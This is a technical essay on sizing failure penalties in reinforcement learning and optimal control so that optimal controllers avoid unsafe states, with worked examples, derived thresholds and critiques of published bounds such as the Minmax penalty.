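**Avoid charging the system for staying alive.** Suppose that staying in a viable state costs 1 per step, while leaving costs nothing and leads to failure one step later. Staying forever is worth −1/(1 − γ) and leaving is worth −γp, so the penalty has to exceed 1/(γ(1 − γ)). Adding 1 to the reward for every step before failure makes staying free and reduces the requirement to 1/γ:

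| γ | Penalty needed with the charge | After adding 1 per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11.1 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 11.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.99 | 101 | 1.01 |

Adding a constant to the reward doesn't change how safe controllers rank against each other, because each of them collects it forever and gains the same amount. But a controller in an unviable state also collects the constant until it fails. If failure can take a long time, this extra reward partly offsets the benefit of adding the constant, and the engineer should check the effect before relying on it.

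**The discount factor and the reward are best chosen together.** The middle column of the table rises at both ends because a controller with a low γ gives too little weight to the penalty, while one with a high γ adds up the negative rewards for staying alive over a longer future. Massiani and colleagues find the same pattern in a continuous-time example. The usual remedy for an unstable linear-quadratic controller is to raise γ, but the rewards in such a problem are all negative. If the problem also has a failure set where those rewards stop, raising γ for stability can increase the penalty needed for safety.

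## Choosing a failure penalty that is large enough

Engineers can rarely check the zeroth-order condition directly. Massiani and colleagues also prove that, under one extra assumption, a finite penalty is always enough. Their formula for the penalty uses only a few numbers, which an engineer can often estimate.

### The threshold theorem

The extra assumption is that every unviable state leads to failure within a fixed number of steps, H, whatever the controller does. For a car with a top speed of 20 m/s, H is 4. Full braking stops the car from that speed in four seconds, so a car too close to the wall to stop will hit it within that time.

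The proof first limits how much an unviable state can be worth. Let R_U be the highest reward per step in any unviable state. The system collects at most R_U per step until it fails, which takes at most H steps, and the penalty then counts for at least γᴴ of its full size. Allowing for one reward in the failed state itself, this gives

highest V_p over unviable states ≤ R_U(1 + γ + … + γᴴ) − pγᴴ

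Only the last term depends on p, so a larger penalty can push this bound as low as the engineer likes. The values of viable states under safe control don't depend on p at all. Putting the bound into the discrete-time zeroth-order condition and solving for p gives the threshold:

p* = [ R_U(1 + γ + … + γᴴ) + (R_out − R_in)/γ − (lowest V over viable states) ] / γᴴ

R_in and R_out are the same rewards as in that condition. For every p above p*, all optimal controllers are safe and solve the constrained problem. In continuous time, where rewards are rates per second and H is in seconds, the formula is

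p* = [ R_U τ − (lowest V over viable states) ] × e^(H/τ) − R_U τ

We can check the formula on the earlier two-state example. Leaving leads straight into the failure set, so H = 0, and the failed state earns nothing, so R_U = 0. With R_out = 1, R_in = 0 and γ = 0.1, the formula gives 1/0.1 = 10, which is the exact threshold for that example.

For the car, the formula is far from exact. With one point per metre and γ = 0.9, R_U and R_out are both 20, while a car standing still just short of the wall earns nothing, so R_in and the lowest V are both 0. The formula then gives (81.9 + 22.2)/0.656, or about 159, whereas any penalty above 8.2 was enough from 50 m at 20 m/s. The formula's value is larger partly because it has to cover all starting states, and partly because it combines worst cases that cannot occur together. It assumes that an unviable car can earn 20 points per step and still delay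 the crash for four steps, but delaying the crash requires braking, which earns less.

The formula's bound on unviable values requires R_U to be zero or positive, a condition the theorem leaves implicit. If the reward is negative at every unviable step, failing sooner avoids some of those negative rewards, so the engineer should set R_U to 0. The formula also assumes that failure ends the run. Massiani and colleagues note that the theorem still holds if the system can continue after failing, but with a higher threshold, and they leave the calculation to the reader. If the highest reward available anywhere, R, is not negative, the rewards after failure add at most γR/(1 − γ) to the threshold. For a car that could bounce off the wall and drive on, this raises the threshold by 180 points, to about 339.

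### Why a larger penalty costs nothing at the optimum

A penalty larger than necessary does not make the optimal controller overcautious, for example by stopping a car 30 m from the wall. Safe controllers never incur the penalty, so raising it lowers only the scores of controllers that fail. Once the best safe controller scores higher than every unsafe one, it still does at any higher penalty.

If the car starts at 50 m and 20 m/s, for example, its best penalised return falls as the penalty p rises to about 8.2, then stays at 40.1. The car stops in the same place whether p is 20 or 1,000.

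This result assumes that the controller can avoid failure with certainty. It also concerns only the optimum, which a very large penalty can make harder to find. Massiani and colleagues expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best in practice, as it does for other penalty methods in numerical optimisation.

### A robot on a shelf

Massiani and colleagues use a robot on a 1 m shelf to show how the threshold depends on the discount time. The robot can drive in either direction at 0.2 m/s or stand still. It loses 1 point per second on the shelf until it reaches the far end, where it can rest without losing points. If it drives off the near edge, it falls for one second, gaining points at a rate of 1 per second, and then breaks. The reward is deliberately bad because it rewards the robot for falling.

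The decision is hardest at the near edge. From there, driving to the far end takes 5 s and has a discounted cost of τ(1 − e^(−5/τ)). Falling earns τ(1 − e^(−1/τ)), and the penalty then counts for e^(−1/τ) of its size. The two options are equal when

p = [ τ(1 − e^(−5/τ)) + τ(1 − e^(−1/τ)) ] / e^(−1/τ)

| τ (s) | Cost of driving to safety | Reward for falling | Weight of the penalty | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
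| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.007 | 59 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.135 | 6.9 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.368 | 4.4 |
| 1.5 | 1.45 | 0.73 | 0.513 | 4.2 |
| 10 | 3.93 | 0.95 | 0.905 | 5.4 |

The threshold first falls as τ grows, because a less short-sighted robot gives the penalty more weight. At τ = 0.2, discounting over the one-second fall reduces the penalty to 0.7% of its size, so it takes 59 points to outweigh a combined incentive of only 0.4. A larger τ also gives more weight to the long drive to safety, and beyond about τ = 1.45 this effect is stronger, so the threshold rises again. It approaches 6, its value without discounting, with 5 points for the drive and 1 for the fall.

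The general formula gives the exact threshold in this example because its worst cases occur together. The edge is the worst viable position, and the longest possible fall begins right beside it.

Tests can fail to reveal that a penalty is slightly below the threshold. At τ = 1 with no penalty, the optimal controller drives off the shelf from anywhere within 0.55 m of the edge. A penalty of 4 shrinks that zone to 0.32 m and a penalty of 4.4 to about 0.07 m, but it disappears only at 4.42. An engineer who always starts the robot in the middle of the shelf would conclude that 4 is enough.

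The time to failure has an even stronger effect because it appears in an exponent. At τ = 1, lengthening the fall from one second to three raises the threshold from 4.4 to 39. Massiani and colleagues therefore advise penalising the earliest unviable state that the designer can recognise. If a sensor at the edge ends the run there with the penalty, the robot loses the reward for falling and receives the penalty without delay. The threshold at τ = 0.2 then drops from 59 to 0.2.

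The penalty signal can be more general than a failure flag. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) allows any non-negative cost whose expected discounted total, from a viable state, is positive exactly when the controller is unsafe from that state. The paper notes that a signal that also marks unviable states before failure occurs can lower the penalty required and make the problem better conditioned (less sensitive to numerical error).

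### A bound from the reward range

The threshold formula still contains the lowest value of any viable state, which an engineer may not know. Thomas and colleagues avoid this by assuming that a safe controller could earn the lowest possible reward r_min at every step, for a total of r_min/(1 − γ). For their cost C per step after failure, they require

C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max

where r_max is the highest possible reward and H again limits the time to failure from an irrecoverable state. For rewards between 0 and 1 and a horizon of ten steps, this gives the second column below.

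| γ | Published bound on C | Bound on C with one more step | Equivalent single penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 11.7 |
| 0.9 | 1.87 | 2.19 | 21.9 |
| 0.6 | 164 | 275 | 687 |

The third column corrects an apparent off-by-one error. Thomas and colleagues define H from the irrecoverable state, but in their proof they count it from the unsafe action, which comes one step earlier. An unsafe controller can therefore collect H + 1 rewards before the penalty starts, so the exponent should be H + 1. For example, suppose that H = 10, γ = 0.6 and C = 200, which is above the published bound. A safe controller receives 0 at every step, while an unsafe one receives 1 for eleven steps and −200 at every step after that. The unsafe controller's return is 2.49 − 1.81 = 0.68, so the optimal controller fails.

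The threshold theorem supports the correction, because its formula gives exactly the single penalties in the last column when rewards are between 0 and 1, the failed state gives no reward and the lowest viable value is 0. The error made little difference to the experiments of Thomas and colleagues, who used γ = 0.99. One extra step changes C by about 0.01 at that value, but the error matters more for controllers with a smaller γ.

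The small values of C at γ = 0.99 are misleading because the equivalent single penalty is 11.7. As γ approaches 1, that penalty approaches 11, the number of rewards that the unsafe controller can collect before failing.

The penalty needed depends on the sign of the rewards as well as their range. If the rewards lie between −1 and 0 instead, the corrected bound at γ = 0.99 rises to 1.12 per step, or about 112 as a single penalty. A safe controller may then receive a reward of −1 at every step forever, which is the same problem as penalizing the system for staying alive.

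Thomas and colleagues' algorithm takes r_min and r_max from the rewards recorded so far and updates C after each episode. This makes the penalty easy to set without a model, but early data may not contain the most extreme rewards, so the first values of C can be too low.

### When no finite penalty is enough

Both bounds rely on a maximum time to failure. The following example is a new derivation, not a result from either paper, and shows what can happen when there isn't one. A state x changes in continuous time according to

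dx/dt = x + u

where the controller sets u between −1 and 1. The system fails when |x| reaches 2, and its reward per second is x.

At x = 1, full effort towards zero cancels the drift, so the system can rest there. Beyond x = 1 the drift is stronger than any control, so the viability kernel runs from −1 to 1. The best safe plan is to go to x = 1 and stay there, which is worth τ from then on.

Suppose the controller lets the state reach 1 + ε and then pushes back as hard as it can. The excess over 1 still grows as εeᵗ, and the system fails when the excess reaches 1, after ln(1/ε) seconds. This time has no upper limit, because each halving of ε adds 0.69 s.

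The discounted weight of the penalty is therefore e^(−ln(1/ε)/τ) = ε^(1/τ). For τ = 0.5 this is ε². Compared with staying at x = 1, there are three effects:

- The system earns ε(1 − ε) more before it fails, because x is larger.
- It loses 0.5ε² because the rewards stop when it fails.
- It pays pε² for the failure.

The net gain is ε − (p + 1.5)ε². For any finite p, it is positive when ε is below 1/(p + 1.5). With p = 1,000:

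| ε | Time to failure | Net gain from leaving |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.6 s | −0.090 |
| 0.001 | 6.9 s | −0.0000015 |
| 0.0005 | 7.6 s | +0.00025 |
| 0.0001 | 9.2 s | +0.00009 |

Moving from 1 to 1 + ε takes a tiny fraction of a second and earns slightly more than staying, so the move doesn't cancel the gain. No safe controller is optimal from x = 1, however large the penalty. The same holds for every other viable state except −1, since the system can reach x = 1 from all of them.

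The gain is tiny, and a learner might never find it. But exploiting it leads to certain failure, and raising the penalty only delays that failure. Multiplying p by 100 makes the best ε about 100 times smaller, which postpones the failure by 4.6 s.

When the discount time τ is below 1, no finite penalty is large enough. The extra reward from leaving is proportional to ε and the penalty term to ε^(1/τ), which shrinks faster as ε gets smaller. This is because the deviation grows by a factor of e per second, while the weight on future rewards falls by a larger factor. At τ = 1, leaving still gives a higher return at every finite penalty, but only for extremely small ε. Raising τ above 1 makes a finite penalty sufficient. The threshold penalty is τ(2 − τ)/(τ − 1), which is 9.9 at τ = 1.1 and 1.5 at τ = 1.5. From τ = 2, the reward alone keeps the system safe.

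A numerical solution on a grid could hide this problem. If the smallest excursion the grid can represent is 0.01, a penalty of 98.5 makes every excursion unprofitable at τ = 0.5. With a grid ten times finer, the required penalty is 998.5. If the threshold keeps rising as the engineer refines the grid, it comes from the grid, not the system. Massiani and colleagues report the satellite's thresholds of 111 and 136 for only one grid, so we can't tell whether they would converge on finer grids. Discrete time doesn't remove the problem if the controller can still leave the kernel by an arbitrarily small amount.

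### Smooth dynamics and the braking car

Massiani and colleagues attribute this limit to Lipschitz dynamics in general. The example above fits their remark, since its dynamics are Lipschitz and its time to failure has no bound, but the braking car does not fit it.

In continuous time, the car's distance from the wall falls at a rate equal to its speed, and braking reduces that speed at up to 5 m/s². If braking after the car has stopped makes it reverse, these dynamics are Lipschitz too. Yet a car that is travelling at 20 m/s or less and cannot stop in time hits the wall within 4 s. If the car earns one point for each metre driven forwards and τ is about 9.5 s, the continuous-time formula gives a threshold of about 100. With a penalty above that threshold, no controller that crashes from a viable state is optimal.

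The two systems differ in what happens along the edge of the kernel. In the first example, the edge is a resting point well away from failure, and the closer a state outside the kernel starts to it, the longer it can stay nearby. For the car, a braking path along the edge leads to the wall. A car that starts slightly inside the edge stops a millimetre short, while one that starts on the edge touches the wall as it comes to rest. The two paths are almost identical, but only the second incurs the penalty. This produces the jump in value that the zeroth-order condition requires, even though the dynamics are smooth.

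Smooth dynamics are therefore a warning sign, but they don't rule out a finite threshold. The concern is systems that can stay close to the edge of the kernel indefinitely without failing. Unstable systems that can balance at the limit of their control, like the first example, can do this.

Massiani and colleagues argue that an unbounded time to failure is often a flaw in the model. In the linear inverted pendulum, a standard model of a walking robot, some states take infinitely many steps to end in a fall. But in numerical studies of the same and similar models, a walker that can avoid falling can always stop within two steps. Touchdown likewise takes infinitely long in a model of honeybee landings, because the bee slows down in proportion to its remaining height, but real bees extend their legs and land. Such evidence can justify assuming a bounded time to failure. The penalty is then only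 as reliable as that bound, and because H appears in an exponent, underestimating it can make the penalty much too small.

### Exact and inexact penalties

Throughout optimisation, some penalties likewise work at a finite size, while others work only in the limit. *Exact Penalty Functions for Optimal Control Problems II* (Dolgopolik, 2019) calls a penalty *exact* if the penalised and constrained problems have the same globally optimal solutions whenever the penalty coefficient is above some finite value.

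A one-variable example shows why the shape of the penalty matters. Suppose x can be anything from 0 to 2, the reward is x, and the constraint is x ≤ 1.

| Penalty when x exceeds 1 | Best x | Exact? |
|---|---|---|
| a fixed amount p | 1, if p > 1 | yes |
| λ(x − 1) | 1, if λ > 1 | yes |
| λ(x − 1)² | 1 + 1/(2λ), if λ ≥ 0.5 | only as λ goes to infinity |

Exceeding the limit by a small amount δ earns δ more reward. A linear penalty of λδ outweighs this gain once λ is above 1. However large λ is, a quadratic penalty of λδ² is smaller than the gain when δ is small enough, so the best x is still slightly over the limit, at 1.05 for λ = 10 and 1.0005 for λ = 1,000. Engineers still use quadratic penalties because they are smooth. As Dolgopolik notes, exact penalties that don't use derivatives of the problem, such as the linear one, have kinks, which call for special optimisation methods.

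Massiani and colleagues, in *Viability of Future Actions*, interpret the threshold theorem as meaning that the discounted risk ρ is an exact penalty. It is exact because the time to failure is bounded, so a system that has just left the kernel has a risk of at least γᴴ, which works like the fixed penalty in the table. Dolgopolik similarly observes that, in optimisation generally, a finite coefficient is enough if every candidate that breaks the constraint does so by at least some fixed positive amount and the penalised objective is bounded.

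Without such a gap, the same discounted risk can behave quite differently. In the example with dx/dt = x + u, leaving the kernel by ε has a risk of ε^(1/τ), which is a quadratic penalty when τ = 0.5. The best excursion is then 1/(2(p + 1.5)), almost the same expression as in the last row of the table.

#### Penalties on distance and duration

A designer can make the failure penalty increase with how far the system goes beyond a limit, instead of keeping it fixed. Dolgopolik compares two such penalties. The first penalises the largest violation along the whole trajectory. For linear systems with convex limits, this penalty is exact if some controller keeps the system strictly inside the limits at all times (*Slater's condition*). For nonlinear systems, he proves only a local version of this result. The second penalty adds up the violation over time, and his proof that it is exact requires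 further conditions.

Adding up the violation over time gives a weaker penalty because a smaller violation can also be briefer. Suppose the car has to stop at a painted line instead of a wall and can reverse at 5 m/s². If it overshoots by 1 cm and comes straight back, it is past the line for about 0.13 s. An overshoot 100 times smaller lasts a tenth as long, so its accumulated penalty is 1,000 times smaller. If braking later earns a reward proportional to the overshoot, then at every finite penalty coefficient, the reward exceeds the penalty for some small overshoot.

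Kim, Jang and Kim (2026), in *Penalty-Uniform Localization for State-Constrained Policy Iteration*, study a penalty of this kind, equal to the distance outside the permitted region divided by a small number ε. As ε goes to zero, the penalised values converge to the values of the constrained problem. They point out that this result covers only the values, and that trajectories can still leave the region at any finite ε. A designer whose value function has converged therefore still has to check whether the trajectories stay inside.

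Their assumptions also exclude the difficult case above. They assume that the controller can steer inwards from every point of the boundary, so every permitted state is viable, but in that example no control can steer inwards at |x| = 2. They also require the discount rate, 1/τ, to be larger than the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics. This condition alone would not exclude the case, because for dx/dt = x + u it means τ below 1, which is exactly where no finite failure penalty worked.

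Kim and colleagues also show how a strong penalty makes the problem harder to solve numerically. Their method spreads each state slightly over its neighbours, so part of the solution falls outside the permitted region even when the controller steers inwards. They bound the extra cost by a constant times h/ε, where h is the grid spacing. A penalty ten times stronger therefore requires a grid ten times finer to keep the same bound.

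#### Penalties in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement-learning researchers often have to set penalties without any of these bounds. According to *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026), penalty methods need carefully tuned and often large coefficients, and otherwise produce either overcautious controllers or persistent violations. *CSPO* instead combines a quadratic penalty with a linear one. The algorithm raises the linear penalty's coefficient, called a *Lagrange multiplier*, while the constraint is violated and lowers it when the constraint is met with a margin. In the one-number problem, a multiplier of 1 cancels the reward for going over the limit, so even a weak quadratic term prevents a violation. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon prove that the quadratic term doesn't change which solutions satisfy the standard first-order conditions for an optimum.

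Peng, Wu and colleagues (2026) use a similar combination for wireless networks in *Enabling Safety-Critical Wireless Communications via Safe Reinforcement Learning*, and multiply the quadratic coefficient by a factor above 1 as training proceeds. They warn that penalty terms alone create a trade-off between objectives and don't guarantee that a hard limit holds at every moment. Their design handles collision avoidance in a separate safety layer.

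A penalty that has been proved exact may no longer be exact when implemented. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this problem in an algorithm called P3O. P3O's penalty is exact for a large enough finite coefficient, but the practical version of the algorithm replaces the objective with a sample-based approximation.

Many algorithms also reward randomness, and then no finite penalty is exact. They add a bonus of α times the *entropy* of the controller, a measure of how evenly it spreads its choices. The optimal controller then gives every action a positive probability, and an action worth Δ less than another is e^(−Δ/α) times as likely. Suppose there are two actions, the unsafe one is worth 1 less, and α = 0.1. The controller picks the unsafe action with a probability of about 0.000045 per step, so the chance that it does so at least once in 10,000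 steps is about 36%. A larger penalty lowers this probability but never makes it zero.

Massiani and colleagues prove in *Viability of Future Actions* that the penalised problem can still come as close as desired to the constrained one. As a simple remedy, they suggest taking the most probable action in each state after training. Above a finite penalty, these actions match the most probable actions in the constrained problem with the same entropy bonus. This matters for the method of Thomas and colleagues because it builds on soft actor-critic, which uses an entropy bonus, but their bound on C leaves the bonus out.

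*The Weakest Link* (2026) analyses the limit of an infinite penalty for language models that learn to reason within a cost budget. If the best policy in that limit has a finite value, it breaks the budget with probability zero. A finite value requires at least one policy that meets the budget with a finite expected return. If there is none, every policy is worth minus infinity and the objective cannot rank them. The same problem arises in an unviable state. At 30 m from the wall and 20 m/s, the car cannot avoid the crash, but braking reduces its speed at impact to 10 m/s. Under an infinite penalty, braking and holding speed have the same value. A finite penalty does not guarantee that the car brakes either, since both plans reach the wall in the second step and the reward favours covering distance early. To make the car brake there, the designer has to make the penalty depend on the speed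 at impact.

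## Random dynamics and tolerated risk

In every example so far, the same action in the same state has had the same result. Now suppose parts of the road are icy, and a second of full braking slows the car by 5 m/s on dry road but only 4 m/s on ice. The controller now determines only the probabilities of different futures, so the return G and the discounted risk ρ become expected values.

From 20 m/s, the car needs 40 m to stop if the whole road is dry and 50 m if it is all ice. At 60 m from the wall it can still be certain of stopping. At 45 m it cannot, and full braking only makes a crash less likely. A designer might therefore have any of three aims:

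| Aim | When it makes sense | Can a fixed penalty deliver it? |
|---|---|---|
| Never fail | some controller avoids failure with certainty | yes, in a finite model |
| Fail as rarely as possible | every controller carries some risk | yes, in a finite model without discounting, but the penalty may have to be enormous |
| Keep risk below a limit | some risk is acceptable in return for performance | usually not |

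### Never failing

Massiani and colleagues prove their threshold theorem only for deterministic dynamics, though they expect it to extend to uncertain ones. If a model has finitely many states and actions, a short argument shows that a finite penalty is still enough. Call a state viable if some controller avoids failure from it with probability 1. An unsafe controller has a positive discounted risk from at least one viable state. There are only finitely many deterministic controllers, so these positive risks have a smallest value, ρ_min. If rewards lie between r_min and r_max, an unsafe controller can earn at most (r_max − r_min)/(1 − γ) more than a safe one. The penalty is therefore large enough if

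p > (r_max − r_min) / ((1 − γ)ρ_min)

In a deterministic system, a bounded time to failure keeps ρ_min from becoming tiny, but it doesn't when outcomes are random. If an action fails once in a million tries, the penalty has to be at least a million times the reward the action gains.

Once the designer removes every action that might lead out of the viable states, an ordinary reward problem remains. Massiani and colleagues point out that its optimal controller doesn't need to randomise and doesn't depend on where the system starts. Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023), in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, study a controller that switches an aircraft between a trusted backup and an untrusted experimental controller. They similarly prove that, in finite deterministic systems, no rule using randomness or the full history can beat the best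 safe rule that depends only on the current state. They also reshape the reward so that, if the best achievable return is not negative, the optimal controller is safe and solves the original task.

A problem that strictly requires the controller to reach a target, rather than avoid one, may have no optimal solution. Suppose the controller earns a point for every step it waits but must eventually reach the target. Waiting one step longer always scores higher, but waiting forever violates the requirement.

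### Failing as rarely as possible

When no controller can rule out failure, the penalty has to outweigh differences in risk, and these can be very small. Consider a single choice between two actions:

| Action | Reward | Probability of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 1 | 0.010 |
| Slow | 0 | 0.009 |

With a penalty p for failing, the fast action is worth 1 − 0.010p and the slow one −0.009p. The slow action is better only if p is above 1,000. In general, the penalty must exceed the difference in reward divided by the difference in risk. The overall level of risk doesn't matter, so failure probabilities of 0.501 and 0.500 would also require a penalty above 1,000. If the slow action failed with probability 0.0099, the penalty would have to exceed 10,000.

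A larger penalty can now also reduce performance. Suppose a third action has a reward of −100 and fails with probability 0.0089. The optimal controller chooses the slow action for penalties between 1,000 and 1,000,000, and the new action above that. It then gives up 100 points on each try to prevent one failure in 10,000 tries. If caution can increase without limit, so can the reward given up for it. For example, if keeping m metres of extra distance reduces the reward by m points and leaves a failure probability of e^(−m), the best distance for a penalty p is ln p. This is 6.9 m for a penalty of 1,000 and 13.8 m for a million. No penalty is large enough to reach a lowest risk, because more distance always reduces the risk further. Massiani and colleagues likewise expect penalties to harm performance when failure is unavoidable.

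Discounting causes another problem, because a large penalty on ρ minimises the discounted risk rather than the probability of failure. Suppose γ = 0.9, one controller always fails at step 20, and another fails at step 1 with probability 0.2 and otherwise never fails. Their discounted risks are 0.12 and 0.18, so a large penalty favours the controller that always fails.

### The Minmax penalty

Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, avoid discounting and look for a penalty that works for every reward within a known range. In their tasks, every run ends either at a safe goal or in an unsafe state. The designer replaces the reward for entering an unsafe state with a negative number, and the *Minmax penalty* is their formula for that number:

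R̄ = min{ R_min, (R_min − R_max) × D/C }

D is the *diameter*, the longest expected length of a run over all starting states and controllers. C is the *controllability*, which measures how much the choice of controller affects safety. For each pair of controllers, there is a state where their probabilities of ending safely differ most, and C is the smallest of these maximum differences over all pairs.

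The formula is a worst-case version of the ratio in the last example. A risky controller can gain at most the full reward range for D steps, and it adds at least C to the risk. For the fast and slow actions, D is 1 and C is 0.001, so the formula gives −1,000. The exact threshold is −990, because the penalty here replaces the reward for the failing step rather than adding to it.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues illustrate the formula with a *chain-walk*. From the starting state, the controller can aim for a corridor that leads to the goal or for an adjacent unsafe state. With probability q it slips and ends up in the other one. In the corridor, each step reaches the goal with probability 1 − q and otherwise leaves the system where it is. The controller loses 1 point per step. Without slips, it loses 2 points by reaching the goal and 1 by entering the unsafe state, so the optimal controller aims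 for the unsafe state unless the penalty exceeds 2.

| Slip probability q | D | C | Minmax penalty | Exact threshold for this reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | −2 | −2 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 0.5 | −4 | −2.33 |
| 0.4 | 2 | 0.2 | −10 | −2.67 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.8 | −12.5 | −11 |

The last column comes from comparing the expected returns of the two choices, which are equal when the penalty is −(2 − q)/(1 − q). At q = 0.9, slips are so common that aiming for the unsafe state is the safer choice. The table also shows that the formula needs both D and C, because at q = 0.25 using only D or only 1/C would give a penalty of −2, which is too weak.

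The theorem has two parts. The first states that if the reward for unsafe states is below R̄, every optimal controller fails as rarely as possible, whatever the task rewards. This is correct after two repairs:

- C is zero whenever two different controllers are equally safe, as when a maze has two safe routes to the goal. The formula then has no value. It is enough to compare the safest controllers with the others and take the smallest difference.
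- The reward range has to include 0. If it contained only the step cost of −1, the formula would give −1 for the chain-walk without slips, although the threshold is −2. The table uses a range from −1 to 0 because the states that end a run give a reward of 0.

The second part, as stated in the 2023 version, is false. It claims that any reward above R̄ makes the optimal controller unsafe, whatever the task rewards. Suppose one action leads to a safe goal with a reward of 1 and the other leads to an unsafe state. With rewards between 0 and 1, the Minmax penalty is −1. But the optimal controller goes to the goal even if the unsafe state gives 0, because the goal still gives more. If the unsafe state gives −0.5, no goal reward between 0 and 1 makes the controller choose the unsafe state. The chain-walk is another counterexample. At q = 0.25 with a reward of −3 for the unsafe state, aiming for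 the corridor is worth −2.5 and aiming for the unsafe state is worth −2.83, so the optimal controller is as safe as possible.

The Minmax penalty is therefore large enough but not the smallest that works. The gap can be wide because the penalty is calculated as if the risky controller always gained as much as the reward range allows. In the chain-walk near q = 0.5, the two choices have almost the same consequences, so the risky one gains hardly anything. The formula still uses the full reward range, and divides by a C close to zero. Computing D and C requires knowing how every controller behaves, so Nangue Tasse and colleagues estimate the penalty from learned values instead.

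### Keeping risk below a limit

Designers often accept a small risk in return for better performance. The standard model for this is a *constrained Markov decision process*. In a Markov decision process, the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. The constrained version adds limits on expected costs. In the bounded-risk problem, the cost is the discounted risk, which the controller must keep at or below some η > 0.

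Massiani and colleagues show how penalties fail here by adding a risk limit of η = 0.01 to the earlier two-state example, where leaving earns 1 and γ = 0.1. A controller that leaves with probability θ has an expected return of θ and a discounted risk of 0.1θ, so the best controller within the limit leaves with probability 0.1.

The penalised return is θ(1 − 0.1p), and no value of p singles out θ = 0.1:

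| Penalty | Optimal θ | Discounted risk |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 10 | anything from 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.1 |
| 11 | 0 | 0 |

At p = 10, the right controller is optimal, but so is one that always leaves and has ten times the permitted risk, so an algorithm may return either. The penalised problem doesn't depend on the risk limit. If the designer changed the limit to 0.05, the matching penalty would still be 10 and the optimal controllers would be the same.

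A limit on discounted risk can allow a much higher probability of eventual failure. With γ = 0.1, a limit of 0.01 permits failure in 10% of runs if the controller chooses only once whether to stay or leave. If it chooses again after each step in which it stays, leaving with probability 0.091 each time also gives a discounted risk of 0.01, but the system is then certain to fail eventually.

### What a zero duality gap guarantees

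The problem may seem surprising because constrained Markov decision processes have a *zero duality gap*, which people sometimes take to mean that the right penalty solves the constrained problem. Altman proves the zero duality gap in his 1999 textbook, and Paternain and colleagues later proved it for constrained reinforcement learning.

Consider the best value of G − p(ρ − η) over all controllers. A controller within the limit has ρ ≤ η, so its value is at least its return G. The best value is therefore an upper bound on the return of any controller within the limit. In the example, this bound is 0.19 at p = 9, 0.10 at p = 10 and 0.11 at p = 11. The lowest bound, 0.10, equals the best permitted return, so the gap is zero.

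But this only shows that two numbers are equal. At least one optimal controller of the penalised problem must therefore also solve the constrained one, but others may not.

A graph of return against risk shows why. The controllers in the example form a line segment of slope 10 from (0, 0) to (0.1, 1). A penalty p selects the points where a line of slope p touches this segment from above. That line touches the whole segment when p is 10 and only one end otherwise. In larger finite problems, the upper boundary consists of several straight edges, with deterministic controllers at the corners. A penalty can select a corner, but a risk limit usually falls partway along an edge.

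Zero risk, by contrast, is at the left end of the boundary, as is the lowest achievable risk when zero is impossible. Any penalty steeper than the first edge selects that end, so penalties can achieve the other two aims.

If the designer knows the model, a simple remedy is to find the controllers at both ends of the edge and draw one at random before each run. In the example, this means leaving in 10% of runs and staying in the rest. Alternatively, she can set the penalty slightly above 10 and give up the extra return.

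### Adjusting the penalty during operation

Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with several requirements in which no fixed weights work. A robot patrols a base and two sites. From the base it must go to one of the sites, and from a site it can stay or return. It must spend at least a third of its time at each site and otherwise as much time as possible at the base. The robot solves the task by choosing between its two available moves with equal probability, so that it spends a third of its time in each place.

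Suppose the requirements are replaced with a reward of 1 at the base and adjustable rewards at the sites. If both site rewards are below 1, the robot returns to base every second step and spends only half its time at the two sites combined. If either is above 1, the robot stays forever at the site with the higher reward. If both equal 1, every controller earns the same reward.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues solve this by continually adjusting the rewards. Their algorithm raises a site's reward while the robot has spent too little time there and lowers it while the robot has spent more than required. The robot then switches between controllers that are each wrong on their own but meet the requirements on average. Assuming, among other things, that some controller exceeds every requirement, they prove that the long-run shares of time meet the requirements with probability 1. The long-run reward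 falls short of the optimum by at most an amount proportional to the size of the adjustments.

The adjustments have to continue after training, because stopping them leaves the robot with one of the wrong controllers. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues therefore use *state augmentation*, which adds the current site rewards, or *multipliers*, to the state. They train one controller for all values of the multipliers and keep updating the multipliers while it runs. In a test that required spending 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of the time in four regions, all 100 runs of 200,000 steps met the requirements.

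When applied to failures, the method can meet the risk limit on average while making some runs certain to fail. In the two-state example, suppose the algorithm adjusts the penalty p after each run in proportion to the difference between that run's risk and the limit. Leaving exceeds the limit by 0.09 and staying falls below it by 0.01, so the controller leaves about once every ten runs. Each run is either certain to fail or certain not to, and anyone who knows the current penalty can tell which. Choosing the controller at random gives the same average but an equal risk for every run. This difference would matter to passengers, though it hardly matters for time spent at a site.

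### Carrying a budget in the state

Some risks build up within a run, such as heat in a motor. The best action then depends on how much of the allowance is left, which the ordinary state may not include. Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties*, add the cost accumulated so far to the state. If a run's total cost exceeds a budget c_max, they subtract λ times that total from its return. They derive values of λ that are large enough for different requirements:

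| Requirement | Sufficient λ |
|---|---|
| No run exceeds the budget | infinite |
| At most a share α of runs exceeds it | (Ψ* − Ψ̄)/(α × c_max) |
| The average cost stays within it | (Ψ* − Ψ̄)/φ* |

Here Ψ* is the best return without a limit, and Ψ̄ is the best return if no run may exceed the budget. The slack φ* is the budget minus the largest possible contribution to the average cost from runs that stay within the budget. If some controller always uses the budget exactly, the slack is zero and the last formula gives no finite value.

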